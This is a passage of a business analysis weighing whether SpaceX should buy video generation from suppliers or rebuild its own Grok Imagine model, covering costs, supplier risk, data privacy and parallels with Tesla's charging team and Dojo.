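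Buying video generation from a supplier saves the cost of developing a model, and the supplier provides the chips that run it. Whether it is cheaper overall depends on how much video customers make. Suppose an in-house team costs $115 million a year in salaries and lost chip rent, and its model costs 2 cents to run per second of video, while a supplier charges 7 cents. Each six-second clip then costs 30 cents more from the supplier, so buying is cheaper below about 380 million clips a year, or roughly a million a day.

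At that price, buying as many clips as Grok Imagine made in January would have cost about $17 million a day, so outside models could not replace SpaceX's own generator in a popular consumer app unless SpaceX limited use or charged much more. They could replace it in Grok Bot, which may never need a million clips a day.

SpaceX would also have less control, because a supplier can raise its prices, change its filters or leave the market. Sora's closure left developers who used its API looking for a replacement, and SpaceX already faces the loss of OpenAI's models in Cursor. SpaceX could reduce this risk by using several suppliers, as long as their models are similar enough that customers wouldn't mind a switch.

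Requests sent to an outside model can contain a customer's private documents, product designs or unreleased advertisements. 송 found no published terms explaining how SpaceX and its suppliers handle such data. SpaceX may also learn less than it would from running its own model. It can see what a customer asked for and whether they kept the result, but it cannot inspect or retrain the supplier's model. Depending on the contract, the supplier may be able to learn from the requests instead.

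Two models that split a task can also do worse than a single model. Wu and colleagues compared one model that planned and carried out difficult image edits with a pair that divided the work. The single model did better, even though both systems had the same base model and training data. In the pair, one model had to give the other its plan as written instructions, and some visual details are hard to put into words. Grok Bot would have the same problem if it had to describe a scene to an outside generator, though an excellent outside model might still beat a mediocre one built into Grok.

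SpaceX could instead run an open model on its own GPUs. This would keep customers' data in-house and avoid the cost of training a model from scratch, but SpaceX would still have to pay for generating each clip. Quality might also suffer. On the basic level of the physics test in *PhysQ2QBench*, two proprietary models averaged 3.41 out of 5, while six open models averaged 2.53.

### Signs that SpaceX may be rebuilding

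The layoffs may mean that SpaceX is reorganising its video work instead of abandoning it. QbitAI found a new SpaceX job advertisement for a multimodal engineer to work on both understanding and generation. The advertisement and the decision to move Grok Imagine into the main assistant would both fit a plan to build video into the main Grok model. Such a plan would also be consistent with Musk's AGI claim.

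One advertisement is weak evidence for a plan that large. "Multimodal" can refer to images or sound as well as video, and the new engineer might only maintain existing features. Laying off the people who knew the system would also make it harder to rebuild. Several senior hires or a new video model would be much better evidence.

Musk has previously cut a team and then partly reversed the decision. In spring 2024 Tesla dismissed its charging team of about 500 people, then rehired some within weeks. Tesla still had a large charging network to run and expand, so it soon needed their knowledge. SpaceX also has to keep Imagine running, but its remaining staff may be able to do that without developing a new model. No reports of rehiring from the Imagine team seem to have appeared by early December.

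Tesla's Dojo project, an in-house supercomputer for training its driving software, is a closer parallel. Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025 and could buy chips from Nvidia and other companies instead, much as SpaceX can now buy images and video. The closure supports the view that Musk will give up an in-house technology when suppliers offer a good alternative. But in January 2026 he said that Tesla would restart work on the next version, Dojo3, once the design of another chip was in good shape. SpaceX could likewise return to video after Grok catches up in coding, although it might then have to recruit a largely new team.
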